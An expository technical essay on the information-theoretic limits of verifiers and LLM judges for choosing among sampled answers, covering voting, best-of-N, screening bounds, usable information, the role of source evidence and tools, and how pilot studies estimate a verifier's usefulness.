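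By the chain rule, the extra verdicts cannot have reduced the information about correctness. The majority rule discards that information by accepting an answer even when some checks reject it. The convincing wrong answers usually get at least one rejection, so a selector that submits only answers accepted nine times out of nine would be right 93% of the time in this example, compared with 51% for a majority of nine.

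Iyengar tested the condition using recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, using nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so the likelihood ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. The limit fell on 61% of problems, but its average over all problems barely changed, and the accuracy of the submitted answers changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further calls often repeated the mistake.

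On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptances of correct ones by 7%. The limit rose on 86% of questions, from 0.57 to 0.64 on average. Selection accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

These gains do not account for the budget that the extra calls use. When a judge call used as much of the budget as generating an answer, always using nine calls was 3.8 points less accurate on GPQA than the best division of the same budget, and never using more than one call was 2.6 points less accurate.

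### Averaging repeated scores

Averaging has a similar limit when a verifier gives numerical scores. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied models that score their own answers repeatedly. They measured ranking error, the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the wrong one scores at least as high. If this happens to a given pair with probability r, its expected error splits into two parts:

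r = r² + r(1 − r)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the correct answer has the higher average score but noise sometimes reverses the order, averaging more scores brings r towards 0, and both parts disappear. If the wrong answer has the higher average score, averaging brings r towards 1. The variance still disappears, but the bias grows, so the model ranks the pair wrongly every time.

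The experiments used two open models on mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, with 128 candidates per problem. When the number of scoring rounds rose from 10 to 20, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. The researchers estimated that with unlimited rounds, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error. Selection accuracy levelled off an average of 14 percentage points below coverage. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight attempts at terminal tasks, accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage.

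Scoring several candidates together can reduce the bias, because the judge model can compare them. One mathematics problem was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. A wrong solution relied on the assumption that all three were greater than 1. The model gave this solution the top mark of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when scoring it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials when scoring it in random groups of four. In one of the group trials, the model identified a difference between two final answers and then found the faulty assumption.

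A different judge can also help. For answers written by Qwen3.5-4B, replacing the model's own scores with those of GPT-OSS-20B reduced the ranking error from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming problems and raised selection accuracy from 57% to 72%. GPT-OSS-20B was also more capable, so the gain does not come from independence alone. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B but ranked 14% of pairs differently, and each model was right on about half of those. Buvanesh and colleagues conclude that models with similar overall bias can be wrong about different pairs.

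### Agreement among candidates

Candidates that reach the same final answer can also be evidence for one another. If a model's mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the most common answer is probably correct even if most candidates are wrong. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are correct and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, the correct answer will be the most common almost every time, given enough samples.

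But if 40% of the model's answers are the same wrong answer, voting does worse than a single sample, which is still right 30% of the time. With 100 samples, the correct answer gets more votes than the wrong one only about 11% of the time, and with 400 samples, less than 1%. Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples grows, a vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

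On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy levelled off at about 45%, but the small Llama model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong but the wrong answers were scattered.

Voting reaches this limit because the model favours a wrong answer, not because the effective number of votes is small. When the task is to answer one given problem, the samples are close to independent. Bay and Yearick also applied Kish's formula to repeated samples and found that 10,000 answers to one problem are worth only about two independent observations, but that figure applies to estimating a model's average accuracy over a whole set of problems, where answers to one problem give little information about the others.

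### Combining votes with scores

A selector can exceed the precision limit by using the candidates' answers as well as the verifier's verdicts. In the worked example, a selector that submits a random accepted candidate is right at most 69% of the time. If it instead submits the most common answer among the accepted candidates, it can do better even when all the wrong candidates give the same answer, because the correct answer is more than twice as common as the wrong one among those accepted. It is then right about 87% of the time with 32 candidates, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more are drawn.

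On harder problems, the same method can reduce accuracy. At a base rate of 0.05, 4.5% of candidates are correct and accepted, and 9.5% are wrong and accepted. Submitting a random accepted candidate gives the right answer up to 32% of the time. In a large pool, voting among the accepted candidates will almost always fail if the wrong ones all agree, but will usually succeed if they are scattered over many answers.

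*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to numerical scores. The researchers observe that best-of-N often gives different answers when run again on fresh samples. With 64 candidates, its chance of being right was between 10% and 90% on about 175 of 500 mathematics problems. On many such problems, the correct answer may still be the one it chooses most often.

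Running best-of-N many times would be expensive, so the method reuses one pool:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Take thousands of random samples of m candidates from this pool, where m is smaller than N. The same candidate may appear more than once.
3. Find the highest-scoring candidate in each sample.
4. Submit the answer that wins most often.

If m equaled N, the highest-scoring candidate would appear in about 63% of the samples and win every sample it appeared in, so the method would reproduce best-of-N. Setting m near the square root of N works well. The table gives accuracies for one combination of generator and reward model, with 128 candidates per problem.

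| Method | MATH-500 | Chemistry questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.0% | 49.0% | 77.7% |
| Vote | 66.4% | 52.5% | 76.2% |
| Vote weighted by score | 67.5% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
| Majority of the Bests | 70.0% | 56.5% | 77.4% |

The method improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and question set. It helped most when the generator and the scores were good enough to make the correct answer the most frequent winner, but not good enough for best-of-N to choose it reliably. It can do worse than best-of-N when correct candidates are rare but the scores are accurate, because the smaller samples may miss the few correct candidates. Rakhsha and colleagues note that it works only for tasks with a definite final answer, since two essays or programs rarely match exactly.

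### Screening before checking

If an accurate check takes too many resources to run on every candidate, a developer can screen a large pool with a verifier that uses fewer resources and run the accurate check only on the most promising candidates. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) derives a limit on this approach for records that may or may not be informative. The same argument applies to candidates that may or may not be correct.

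Suppose the noisy verifier screens K candidates and provides J bits of information about whether each is correct. An accurate verifier then checks B of them. Let h be the share of checked candidates that are correct. The bound on h follows in three steps.

1. The choice of which candidates to check depends only on the screening scores. By the data-processing inequality, it carries at most J bits per candidate about correctness.
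2. This information is an average of KL divergences from the base rate p, taken over the checked and unchecked groups. The checked group is a fraction B/K of the pool, so its divergence is at most JK/B.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this divergence is at least (2/ln 2)(h − p)² bits.

Combining the last two steps and multiplying h by B gives

correct candidates among those checked ≤ Bp + √((ln 2/2) × JKB)

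The first term is what random checking would find. The second, which You calls information leverage, is the most that screening can add. It grows with the square root of the number of candidates screened, so screening four times as many could at most double the benefit.

You proves that checking the highest-scoring candidates achieves this square-root rate when the screen is very weak and the fraction checked stays fixed. When that fraction becomes very small, the benefit depends on how the screening scores are distributed. The table compares two screens at a base rate of 0.2, with 100 accurate checks. The first gives bell-curve scores that provide about 0.01 bits of information per candidate. The second, the earlier verifier that accepts 1% of correct candidates and no wrong ones, provides even less.

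| Candidates screened | Correct among 100 checked, bell-curve screen | Correct among 100 checked, rare but certain screen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 100 |

For the bell-curve screen, the bound allows up to 39 correct candidates when 1,000 are screened and 79 when 10,000 are, so the actual results fall further below the bound as more candidates are screened. The benefit per check grows only as √(2 ln(K/B)) for bell-curve scores (You).

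Heavy-tailed scores, which occasionally provide much stronger evidence than usual, do better. If the upper tail of the scores follows a power law with exponent ν, the benefit grows as (K/B)^(1/ν). If ν = 4, each tenfold increase in screening multiplies the benefit by about 1.8, at least until most of the checked candidates are correct.

A developer who needs only one correct answer can gain a lot from even a weak screen. If 20% of candidates are correct, accurately checking five random ones finds a correct answer 67% of the time. This rises to about 88% if the bell-curve screen first picks the top 5 of 500 candidates.

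## Can more thinking or more evidence take a verifier past the limit?

For many problems, the text of the question and the candidate answer together determine whether the answer is correct. For example, anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it. The conditional entropy of Q given the full text is then zero, so Fano's inequality allows a verifier that never errs. Real verifiers still make mistakes on such problems, but they often make fewer when they check for longer.

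The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* states this puzzle in terms of the data-processing inequality. Suppose a language model writes a critique of a solution, or invents test cases and runs the solution on them. Correctness depends only on the problem and the solution, so the extra text cannot add information about whether the solution is correct. A verifier can still benefit, because the extra text contains results that would take a lot of computation to obtain.

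The bounds in the earlier sections allow for this because they depend on the information in the score, S. A verifier computes S from the text, and S may capture only part of what the text reveals about Q.

### Missing evidence and missing computation

Let "text" stand for everything the verifier can use, including the problem, the candidate and any attached documents. If the verifier computes S from the text, with or without added randomness, then

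H(Q|S) = H(Q|text) + I(Q;text|S)

The equation holds because the score adds no information about Q once the text is known. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited thought, and only new evidence can reduce it. The second term is the information about Q in the text that the score lacks, and better computation can recover it.

In the worked example, the base rate is 0.2, the verifier is right nine times in ten, and a verdict leaves 0.364 bits of uncertainty. If the candidates are answers to arithmetic problems, the first term is zero, and a careful enough check could remove all 0.364 bits.

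More thinking cannot take a verifier past the limit, though, when it checks claims about a document it cannot see. Suppose the document supports half of the claims, and the wording of a claim provides only 0.1 bits about whether it is one of them. H(Q|text) is then 0.9 bits, so by Fano's inequality the verifier will be wrong at least 32% of the time.

In experiments by Buvanesh and colleagues, a model usually caught one faulty solution only when scoring it in a group. The model was missing computation, because the problem and the solution contained enough information to expose the mistake.

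### Information that a limited verifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that depends on the observer's abilities. It starts with a predictive family, V, which is the set of prediction rules that the observer can use. Each rule reads the text and gives a probability to each possible value of Q. The log loss of a prediction is log₂(1/r), where r is the probability it gave to the true value. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any rule in the family achieves:

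H_V(Q|text) = min over rules in V of average log loss

Predictive V-information is the reduction in V-entropy that comes from seeing the text:

I_V(text→Q) = H_V(Q) − H_V(Q|text)

Here H_V(Q) is the lowest average log loss without the text. The observer must also be able to ignore the text and make the same prediction every time, so V-information is never negative. If the family contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information.

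This definition applies to the verifier in the worked example if the family is all rules that use only its verdict. The best such rule gives the true probability of correctness after each verdict, so its average log loss is H(Q|S) and the V-information is I(Q;S), or 0.358 bits. Giving the verifier more time enlarges the family, which cannot raise the V-entropy because all the old rules are still available.

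A pointwise version measures how much the text helps on a single example. It is the logarithm of the probability that the rule gives to the true value with the text, divided by the probability without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this can be negative, which means that ignoring the text would have given a better prediction. In the worked example, the values are:

| Verdict | True quality | Share of candidates | Pointwise information (bits) |
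|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct | 18% | 1.79 |
| Accept | Wrong | 8% | −1.38 |
| Reject | Correct | 2% | −2.89 |
| Reject | Wrong | 72% | 0.28 |

The average, weighted by the shares, is again 0.358 bits.

A form of Fano's inequality also holds for limited verifiers. Consider a rule that guesses whether a candidate is correct and is wrong with probability e. If the family lets the rule attach a fixed confidence of 1 − e to every guess, its average log loss is h(e). The V-entropy is the lowest loss in the family, so

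H_V(Q|text) ≤ h(e)

A limited verifier can therefore have a minimum error rate above zero even when the text settles the question.

The error rate also has a ceiling. When the best rule in the family gives the wrong value the higher probability, it gives the true value a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit. Guessing the more probable value is therefore wrong at most a fraction H_V(Q|text) of the time. This ceiling is twice the one Hellman and Raviv proved for ordinary entropy, because a limited rule's probabilities may not match the true frequencies.

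### How computation can create usable information

Suppose a verifier must classify large numbers as prime or not, but has time for only one multiplication per number. Half the numbers are prime and the rest are products of two large primes. If one multiplication isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, the number alone provides no V-information, even though it fully determines the answer.

Now suppose each number comes with a proposed pair of factors. For 8,616,460,799, the pair is 89,681 and 96,079, and a single multiplication confirms that the number is not prime. If every composite number comes with its factors, and every prime comes with a pair that fails the check, the V-information rises to 1 bit. The factors make the answer easy to check, but the mutual information is 1 bit with or without them, because the number alone determines whether it is prime.

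Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. An observer with unlimited computation can recover the message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict from them. A program that processes ordinary language can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption increases the information the program can use.

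Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity that need not obey it.

A practical advantage of V-information is that it can be estimated from samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true value when the family of rules is simple enough. However, *Ordered V-information Growth* reports that they tend to be too high even for simple families such as shallow neural networks. A rule fitted to a sample also fits some of the sample's noise, which can look like information.

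### Answers that are hard to extract

Sometimes no practical amount of thinking is enough. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how random such strings appear to an observer with limited computing time. They consider all programs that assign probabilities within the time limit and choose the one that minimises its own length plus its average log loss. The loss of this program is the time-bounded entropy. If a generator stretches k random bits into n bits, the ordinary entropy of the output is k. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is more than

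n − 2 − nε

where ε is the negligible advantage that an efficient test can have. With a 256-bit seed and an output of a million bits, the string has 256 bits of entropy for an unlimited observer but would appear to have almost a million for a practical one.

In one verification problem, half of the candidates are million-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator, half are million-bit strings of coin tosses, and a candidate is correct if it came from the generator. The string almost always determines whether the candidate is correct, because only a tiny fraction of million-bit strings are possible outputs. A verifier with unlimited time could check by trying every seed, but an efficient verifier can do hardly better than guess, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator. If the candidate includes its seed, checking it is easy, because the verifier can run the generator on that seed and compare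 the output with the string.

*Computational relative entropy* (2025) finds a similar gap for KL divergence, which physicists call relative entropy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two quantum states can have infinite divergence for an unlimited observer and zero divergence for an observer with limited computation. The bound on finding one correct candidate in a pool used the divergence between the scores of correct and wrong candidates. Even if the texts of correct and wrong candidates have a large divergence, a practical verifier's scores for them are not guaranteed to differ at all.

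A formal proof has the same role as the factors or the seed. It may take years to find, but a proof checker can verify it step by step.

### Judging claims without their source

When the text lacks the deciding facts, the verifier needs more evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), researchers at the company Hosho, measured how much this matters for language-model judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, they gave judges the same items with and without the source material that the answers had to respect.

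In one example, someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a home. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

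The clearest comparison tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset in which human annotators had recorded whether a document supports each claim. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong claims a judge flags and the share of correct claims it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but all three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

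The accuracies Kumar and colleagues reported are enough to bound the information in a verdict, which they did not estimate. Because the sample contained equal numbers of correct and wrong claims, Fano's inequality and Hu and Xing's ceiling imply that a verdict carries between 0.02 and 0.09 bits at a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and between 0.23 and 0.35 bits at 0.775. The document also reduced the share of correct claims that were flagged from 43% to 15%. At a base rate of 0.2, error rates like these would limit selection accuracy to about 0.25 without the document and about 0.43 with it.

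Kumar and colleagues explain the gap with the data-processing inequality, arguing that a judge, however capable, cannot recover a distinction that its input does not contain. This is correct, but the inequality does not measure how much the wording of a claim reveals or how much a judge already knows from training. A judge that had memorised the documents would not need a copy of them. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the three judges' similar scores as a plateau over a narrow range, not as a bound on what a judge can achieve without the source.

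Extra analysis of the same text did not replace the source. The researchers added a program that looked for contradictions among an answer's own statements. The share of marked errors that the judge found fell from 65% to 30%, though it also raised fewer false alarms. The errors contradicted the source, while the answers were consistent with themselves. (A language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, so these two percentages are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact results.)

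On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, computation mattered more than evidence. The problem statement contains all the evidence a judge needs to check a solution, but showing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash increased the share of its complaints that were justified only from 14% to 20%. When a smaller model revised its solutions in response to these complaints, its accuracy did not improve. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and had the same evidence, the smaller model's accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points.

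### When more material or more bits do not help

The chain rule implies that additional material cannot reduce the information available to a judge. It can still make a real judge less accurate, because real judges do not always ignore unhelpful material. Kumar and colleagues tested this on summaries of news articles by giving the judge a second, human-written summary known to be correct.

| Material shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy |
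|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| Correct reference summary | 0.552 |
| Source article | 0.769 |
| Source article and reference summary | 0.618 |

An article has many acceptable summaries. When the judge was given a reference summary, it flagged many correct sentences, probably because the reference did not mention the same facts. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no extra material, 0.852 with the relevant facts and 0.919 with the correct answer.

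The researchers also tested whether reports with more bits are more useful. A language model wrote answers to prompts containing several requirements, a judge reported on the answers, and the model revised them. A program then counted how many requirements the revised answers met.

| Report given to the model | Change in share of requirements met (percentage points) | Satisfied requirements wrongly reported as failed |
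|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | +5.9 | not applicable |
| Score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 | not applicable |
| Free text | +5.9 | 52% |
| Judge's list of failed requirements | +1.3 | 60% |
| Exact list from the checking program | +7.4 | 1% |

The exact list produced the largest gain, although it had the fewest distinct reports of any format that named defects. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and the judge's scores had an entropy of 1.56 bits. The benefit of a report therefore did not consistently increase with the number of bits, though the most accurate format did produce the largest gain and the least accurate the smallest.

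This does not contradict the information bounds. The 1.56 bits measure how much the scores varied, not how much they revealed about the errors. Random scores could have an entropy of 2.32 bits and zero mutual information with quality.

The evidence that accuracy explains the benefit is also limited. Kumar and colleagues noticed the pattern after the ordering they had predicted did not appear. They then found it on two other sets of problems, but each comparison had only three reports, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

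Most of the paper's quantitative predictions, which came from a theory of regulation in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), failed. The researchers wrote down 83 testable statements before the experiments and tested 81. Of these, 32 met the threshold set in advance, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The statements were recorded in a private repository, so outsiders cannot check when they were written. The large benefit of the source on LLM-AggreFact was measured directly and does not depend on the theory.

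### A ceiling set by missing context

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a general limit for models that lack some of the relevant context. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt resolves:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If the prompt X is the model's only source of information about Y, the data-processing inequality implies that the model's output contains at most I(X;Y) bits of information about Y.

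Suppose a customer-service system has 16 equally likely replies and the prompt narrows them to 4. H(Y) is 4 bits and the prompt provides 2, so the ceiling R* is 0.5. If the customer's record narrows the replies to 2, it adds 1 bit and raises the ceiling to 0.75. Majumdar proves that extra context C raises the ceiling by I(C;Y|X)/H(Y). Supplying missing facts can close part of the gap, but the rest may come from matters of taste with no fixed answer.

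The derivation is sound under its assumptions, but it makes the strong assumption that the prompt is the model's only source of information about the missing context. A trained model's weights also contain many facts, so the model can answer some questions that can't be answered from the prompt alone.

The ceiling also differs from a success rate. If all 4 replies in the example are acceptable, a model that gives any one of them always succeeds, even though R* is 0.5. Majumdar recognises this problem and gives a separate bound that allows for several acceptable outputs.

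For arithmetic and fully specified programs, R* is 1, so the ceiling imposes no limit. The paper still lists calculators among the tools that raise the ceiling. But under its own theorem, a calculator cannot raise it when the prompt already determines the answer, because the result adds no information (I(C;Y|X) = 0). The calculator helps by doing a calculation the model would otherwise have to do.

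### Calculators, searches and tests

A tool supplies evidence, rather than only computing, if its result could have been different for exactly the same problem and candidate. A search of a customer's records meets this test, but a calculator does not.

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses both kinds of tool to help small verifiers. For mathematics, the verifier writes a short program to check a solution's calculations. For factual questions, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia. The system discards candidates that fail this check and scores the rest with a trained verifier.

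On MATH500, with 64 solutions per problem, a 1-billion-parameter verifier that could run code selected answers more accurately than an 8-billion-parameter verifier that could not. The code contributed no new facts about the problems. In a simpler test, the small verifier became much less accurate as it had to check more three-digit calculations, and running code prevented most of this decline. Writing the code took about 610 tokens per solution, compared with 4,400 for the model's own check.

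Accuracy fell with the tool on geometry problems and on the hardest problems. The system also cannot recover a correct solution once the tool has rejected it.

Kang and colleagues also give a proof that tools are needed, based on how much information about training examples a model must store in its weights. It does not use the data-processing inequality. According to the proof, a verifier without a tool must store an amount that grows with the cube of M to check sums of two numbers below M, while a verifier with a tool needs to store nothing. This is too strong as a claim about every learning method, because a model that carries out ordinary addition makes no errors and need not remember any examples. The experimental results do not depend on the proof.

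*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compares thinking for longer with using outside feedback. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, attempted 15 difficult programming tasks with a budget of 20,000 tokens each.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 73.3% |
| Best of several samples, chosen by the correct tests | 86.7% |
| One agent revising its program after seeing test results | 97.8% |
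| A proposer and a reviewer that sees test results | 100% |

Li and Shi attribute the limit on longer reasoning to the data-processing inequality, which implies that a model's critique of its own program cannot contain more information about the correct program than the model's weights and the prompt do. The inequality is valid, but it may not limit anything. If the prompt fully specifies the task, it already determines which programs are correct, and the remaining obstacle is computation.

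Li and Shi's own results show that 73.3% was not an information limit. In another run, longer reasoning solved 86.7% of the same tasks when a larger share of the budget went to thinking. A reviewer that reread the code without running it raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13 out of 15. With test results, the increase was from 11 to 14 and took far fewer tokens. They caution that the inequality limits information, not the quality of the result, and they rely on the measurements as evidence.

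The limit on choosing among samples has a different cause. The selector used the correct tests, so it failed only on tasks where no sample was correct. Feedback helped because the model could write a program that was not in the original pool, which raised coverage.

Test results can provide both the output of a computation and new evidence. Running a program is computation, but the expected output may be new evidence if the prompt is unclear about what the program should do. In these experiments, the model saw the expected outputs of failed tests, and the same tests determined its final score. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning which interpretation of the task the tests were based on.

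Li and Shi also found a clear case of missing evidence. A model that judged screenshots of 15 scientific figures rated 14 of them perfect, while a program that measured the layout found only 3 without defects. Some of the figures extended beyond the edge of the screenshot, and the model could not have discovered what was cut off by thinking longer about the image. It also missed small overlaps inside the screenshot, which a model with sharper vision might have found.

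## How is a real verifier's information measured, and when does the measurement stop holding?

The limits in the earlier sections depend on a verifier's error rates or score distributions. For a real verifier, a developer has to estimate these from a pilot, a sample of candidates that someone has labelled as correct or wrong. The estimates describe one verifier working on one generator's candidates, and they can become inaccurate when the candidates change.

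### From labelled candidates to a forecast

Running a pilot takes four steps.

1. Draw several candidates for each of a set of problems, using the generator that will supply candidates later.
2. Label each candidate with a check that is more reliable than the verifier, such as an answer key, a larger set of tests or a human expert.
3. Run the verifier on every candidate, and count how often each score occurs among correct candidates and among wrong ones.
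4. Use the counts to calculate the mutual information, the ROC curve and the expected selection accuracy.

Suppose a verifier gives scores from 0 to 3, and a pilot of 1,000 candidates for equally difficult problems has these results:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 92% | 48 |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 55% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 220 | 15% | 0.73 |
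| 0 | 10 | 500 | 2% | 0.08 |

The uncertainty about a candidate is 0.72 bits before the score and 0.42 bits on average after it, so a score provides 0.30 bits. Lowering the acceptance threshold one score at a time traces the ROC curve, and the area under the curve is 0.89.

For best-of-N, let R_b be the share of all candidates that score b or lower, and c_b the share of candidates scoring b that are correct. The highest score in a pool of N is b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. Iyengar proves that if the selector breaks ties at random, then

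accuracy = Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) c_b

where the sum runs over all scores. In the example, this predicts an accuracy of 0.49 with 4 candidates and 0.79 with 16, with a limit of 0.92.

Real problems vary in difficulty, so a pilot study needs several candidates per problem. Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64, estimates how the base rate varies across problems, and averages the predicted accuracy over that variation.

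### The highest scores are the hardest to measure

In the example, the estimated limit of 0.92 depends on only five wrong candidates. Such small counts vary a lot by chance, and a true average from about 2 to 12 could plausibly produce a count of five. The likelihood ratio of the top score could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 120, and the limit on selection accuracy from 0.83 to 0.97. Over the same range, the mutual information varies only from 0.28 to 0.31 bits, because few candidates score a 3. A pilot can therefore measure a verifier's average information well but leave uncertain how useful the verifier is for large pools.

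If none of 800 wrong candidates gets the top score of 3, the true rate at which wrong candidates get that score could still be as high as 3 in 800, by the usual 95% standard. If 30% of correct candidates score a 3, that rate would limit accuracy among candidates scoring 3 to 0.95 at a base rate of 0.2, but to 0.45 at a base rate of 0.01. Iyengar's forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, which depended heavily on the assumed distribution of the highest scores, had the same weakness.

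A rough estimate of the base rate takes far fewer labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* gets one from 5 to 10 questions with known answers.

With few labels, the estimated mutual information also tends to be too high, because chance differences between correct and wrong candidates are counted as information. For a useless verifier with K possible scores and a pilot of n candidates, the average estimate is about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits instead of zero. With 20 possible scores and 200 candidates, that is 0.07 bits.

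Candidates for the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 candidates for 20 prompts provide less evidence about a verifier than 1,000 candidates for 1,000 prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole prompts. Each round draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates every result using all the candidates for each drawn prompt. The spread of the results over 1,000 rounds shows how uncertain they are.

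The number of useful problems can be much smaller than the test set. On GSM8K, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* had 472 problems whose samples included both correct and wrong answers. Correct answers were in the minority on 141 of them, where a verifier can most improve on a majority vote. On those 141, the verifier selected a correct answer 38% of the time, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

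A developer can also check the verifier's predictions on the selected answers, where they matter most. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* measures calibration on these answers alone. When a well-calibrated verifier gives answers a 90% chance of being correct, 90% of them are correct. A verifier can be well calibrated across all candidates but not on the selected ones, because selection tends to favor answers whose scores are too high.

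Comparing several verifiers or thresholds on the same pilot adds another bias, because the best score is probably inflated by chance, as with the most strongly correlated gene in Russo and Zou's example. Choosing the verifier or threshold on half of the problems and measuring its accuracy on the other half avoids this bias.

### Easy problems can make a verifier look better

A score can distinguish correct candidates from wrong ones across a whole test set just by tracking how easy each problem is. The earlier verifier, which accepted every answer to easy problems and rejected every answer to hard ones, provided 0.28 bits over all candidates but could not help choose among answers to the same problem.

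The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can mislead in the same way. The useless verifier has a pooled AUC of 0.82, but its AUC within each problem is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie and ties count as half.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUC between problems

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both candidates answer the same problem. A selector compares only candidates for the same problem, but these pairs are a tiny part of the pooled figure. If every problem has the same number of candidates, λ is at most 1 divided by the number of problems.

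Iyengar's data from SWE-Bench Verified contain 22 patches for each of 492 software bugs, so when all the patches are pooled, at most one pair in 492 concerns the same bug. The language-model verifier's average score for a bug had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of that bug's patches that were correct. Its AUC was 0.79 pooled and 0.75 among patches for the same bug, so most of its apparent ability was useful for selection. With two candidates, the improvement over a random choice is proportional to 2 × AUC − 1, so the pooled figure would overstate it by about 16%.

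The difference between pooled and within-problem AUC can be much larger. Bulut reconstructed a published test that used a model's internal signals after four tokens of reasoning to predict whether it would solve a problem. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496, no better than chance. In another dataset, of 192,000 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the solution reached an AUC of 0.873. Many published tests use only one attempt per problem and so have no within-problem pairs. In those tests, even a very high AUC cannot show that a signal would help choose among attempts.

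Correlations with graded quality have the same problem. Landesberg used GPT-5 to score responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and compared its scores with the dataset's quality ratings. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores and about four fifths of the variation in the ratings.

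If quality and errors followed bell curves, these correlations would correspond to 0.18 and 0.05 bits per score. By the best-of-N formula, a judge with a correlation of ρ achieves a share ρ of the gain from perfect selection. The pooled correlation therefore predicts a share of 47%, and the within-prompt correlation 27%. The measured share was 21% for a choice among four responses.

Ties probably explain part of the remaining difference. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two thirds of pairs had equal scores. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible gain, compared with 21% using separate scores for the same pairs. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the choice easier. Direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four responses and a limited budget.

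Pooling also distorts forecasts based on verdicts. On GPQA with 64 candidates, nine judge calls produced a gain of 4.8 points. Iyengar forecast a gain of 10.0 points using one true positive rate and one false positive rate for all questions, but both rates varied with difficulty. When Iyengar averaged the formula over the pilot questions, keeping each question's own candidates and judge verdicts together, the forecast was 4.6 points.

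### Dividing up the failures

Low selection accuracy does not show which part of a system needs improvement. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) separates three causes for systems that write several programs and choose one by running tests. The pool may contain no correct program, the tests may not distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, or the selector may use the test results poorly.

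To measure these causes, they record which tests each program passes and fails. A selector that sees only these results cannot distinguish two programs with the same pattern of results. They then calculate the accuracy of an ideal selector that knows which pattern has the highest share of correct programs and picks at random among the programs with that pattern.

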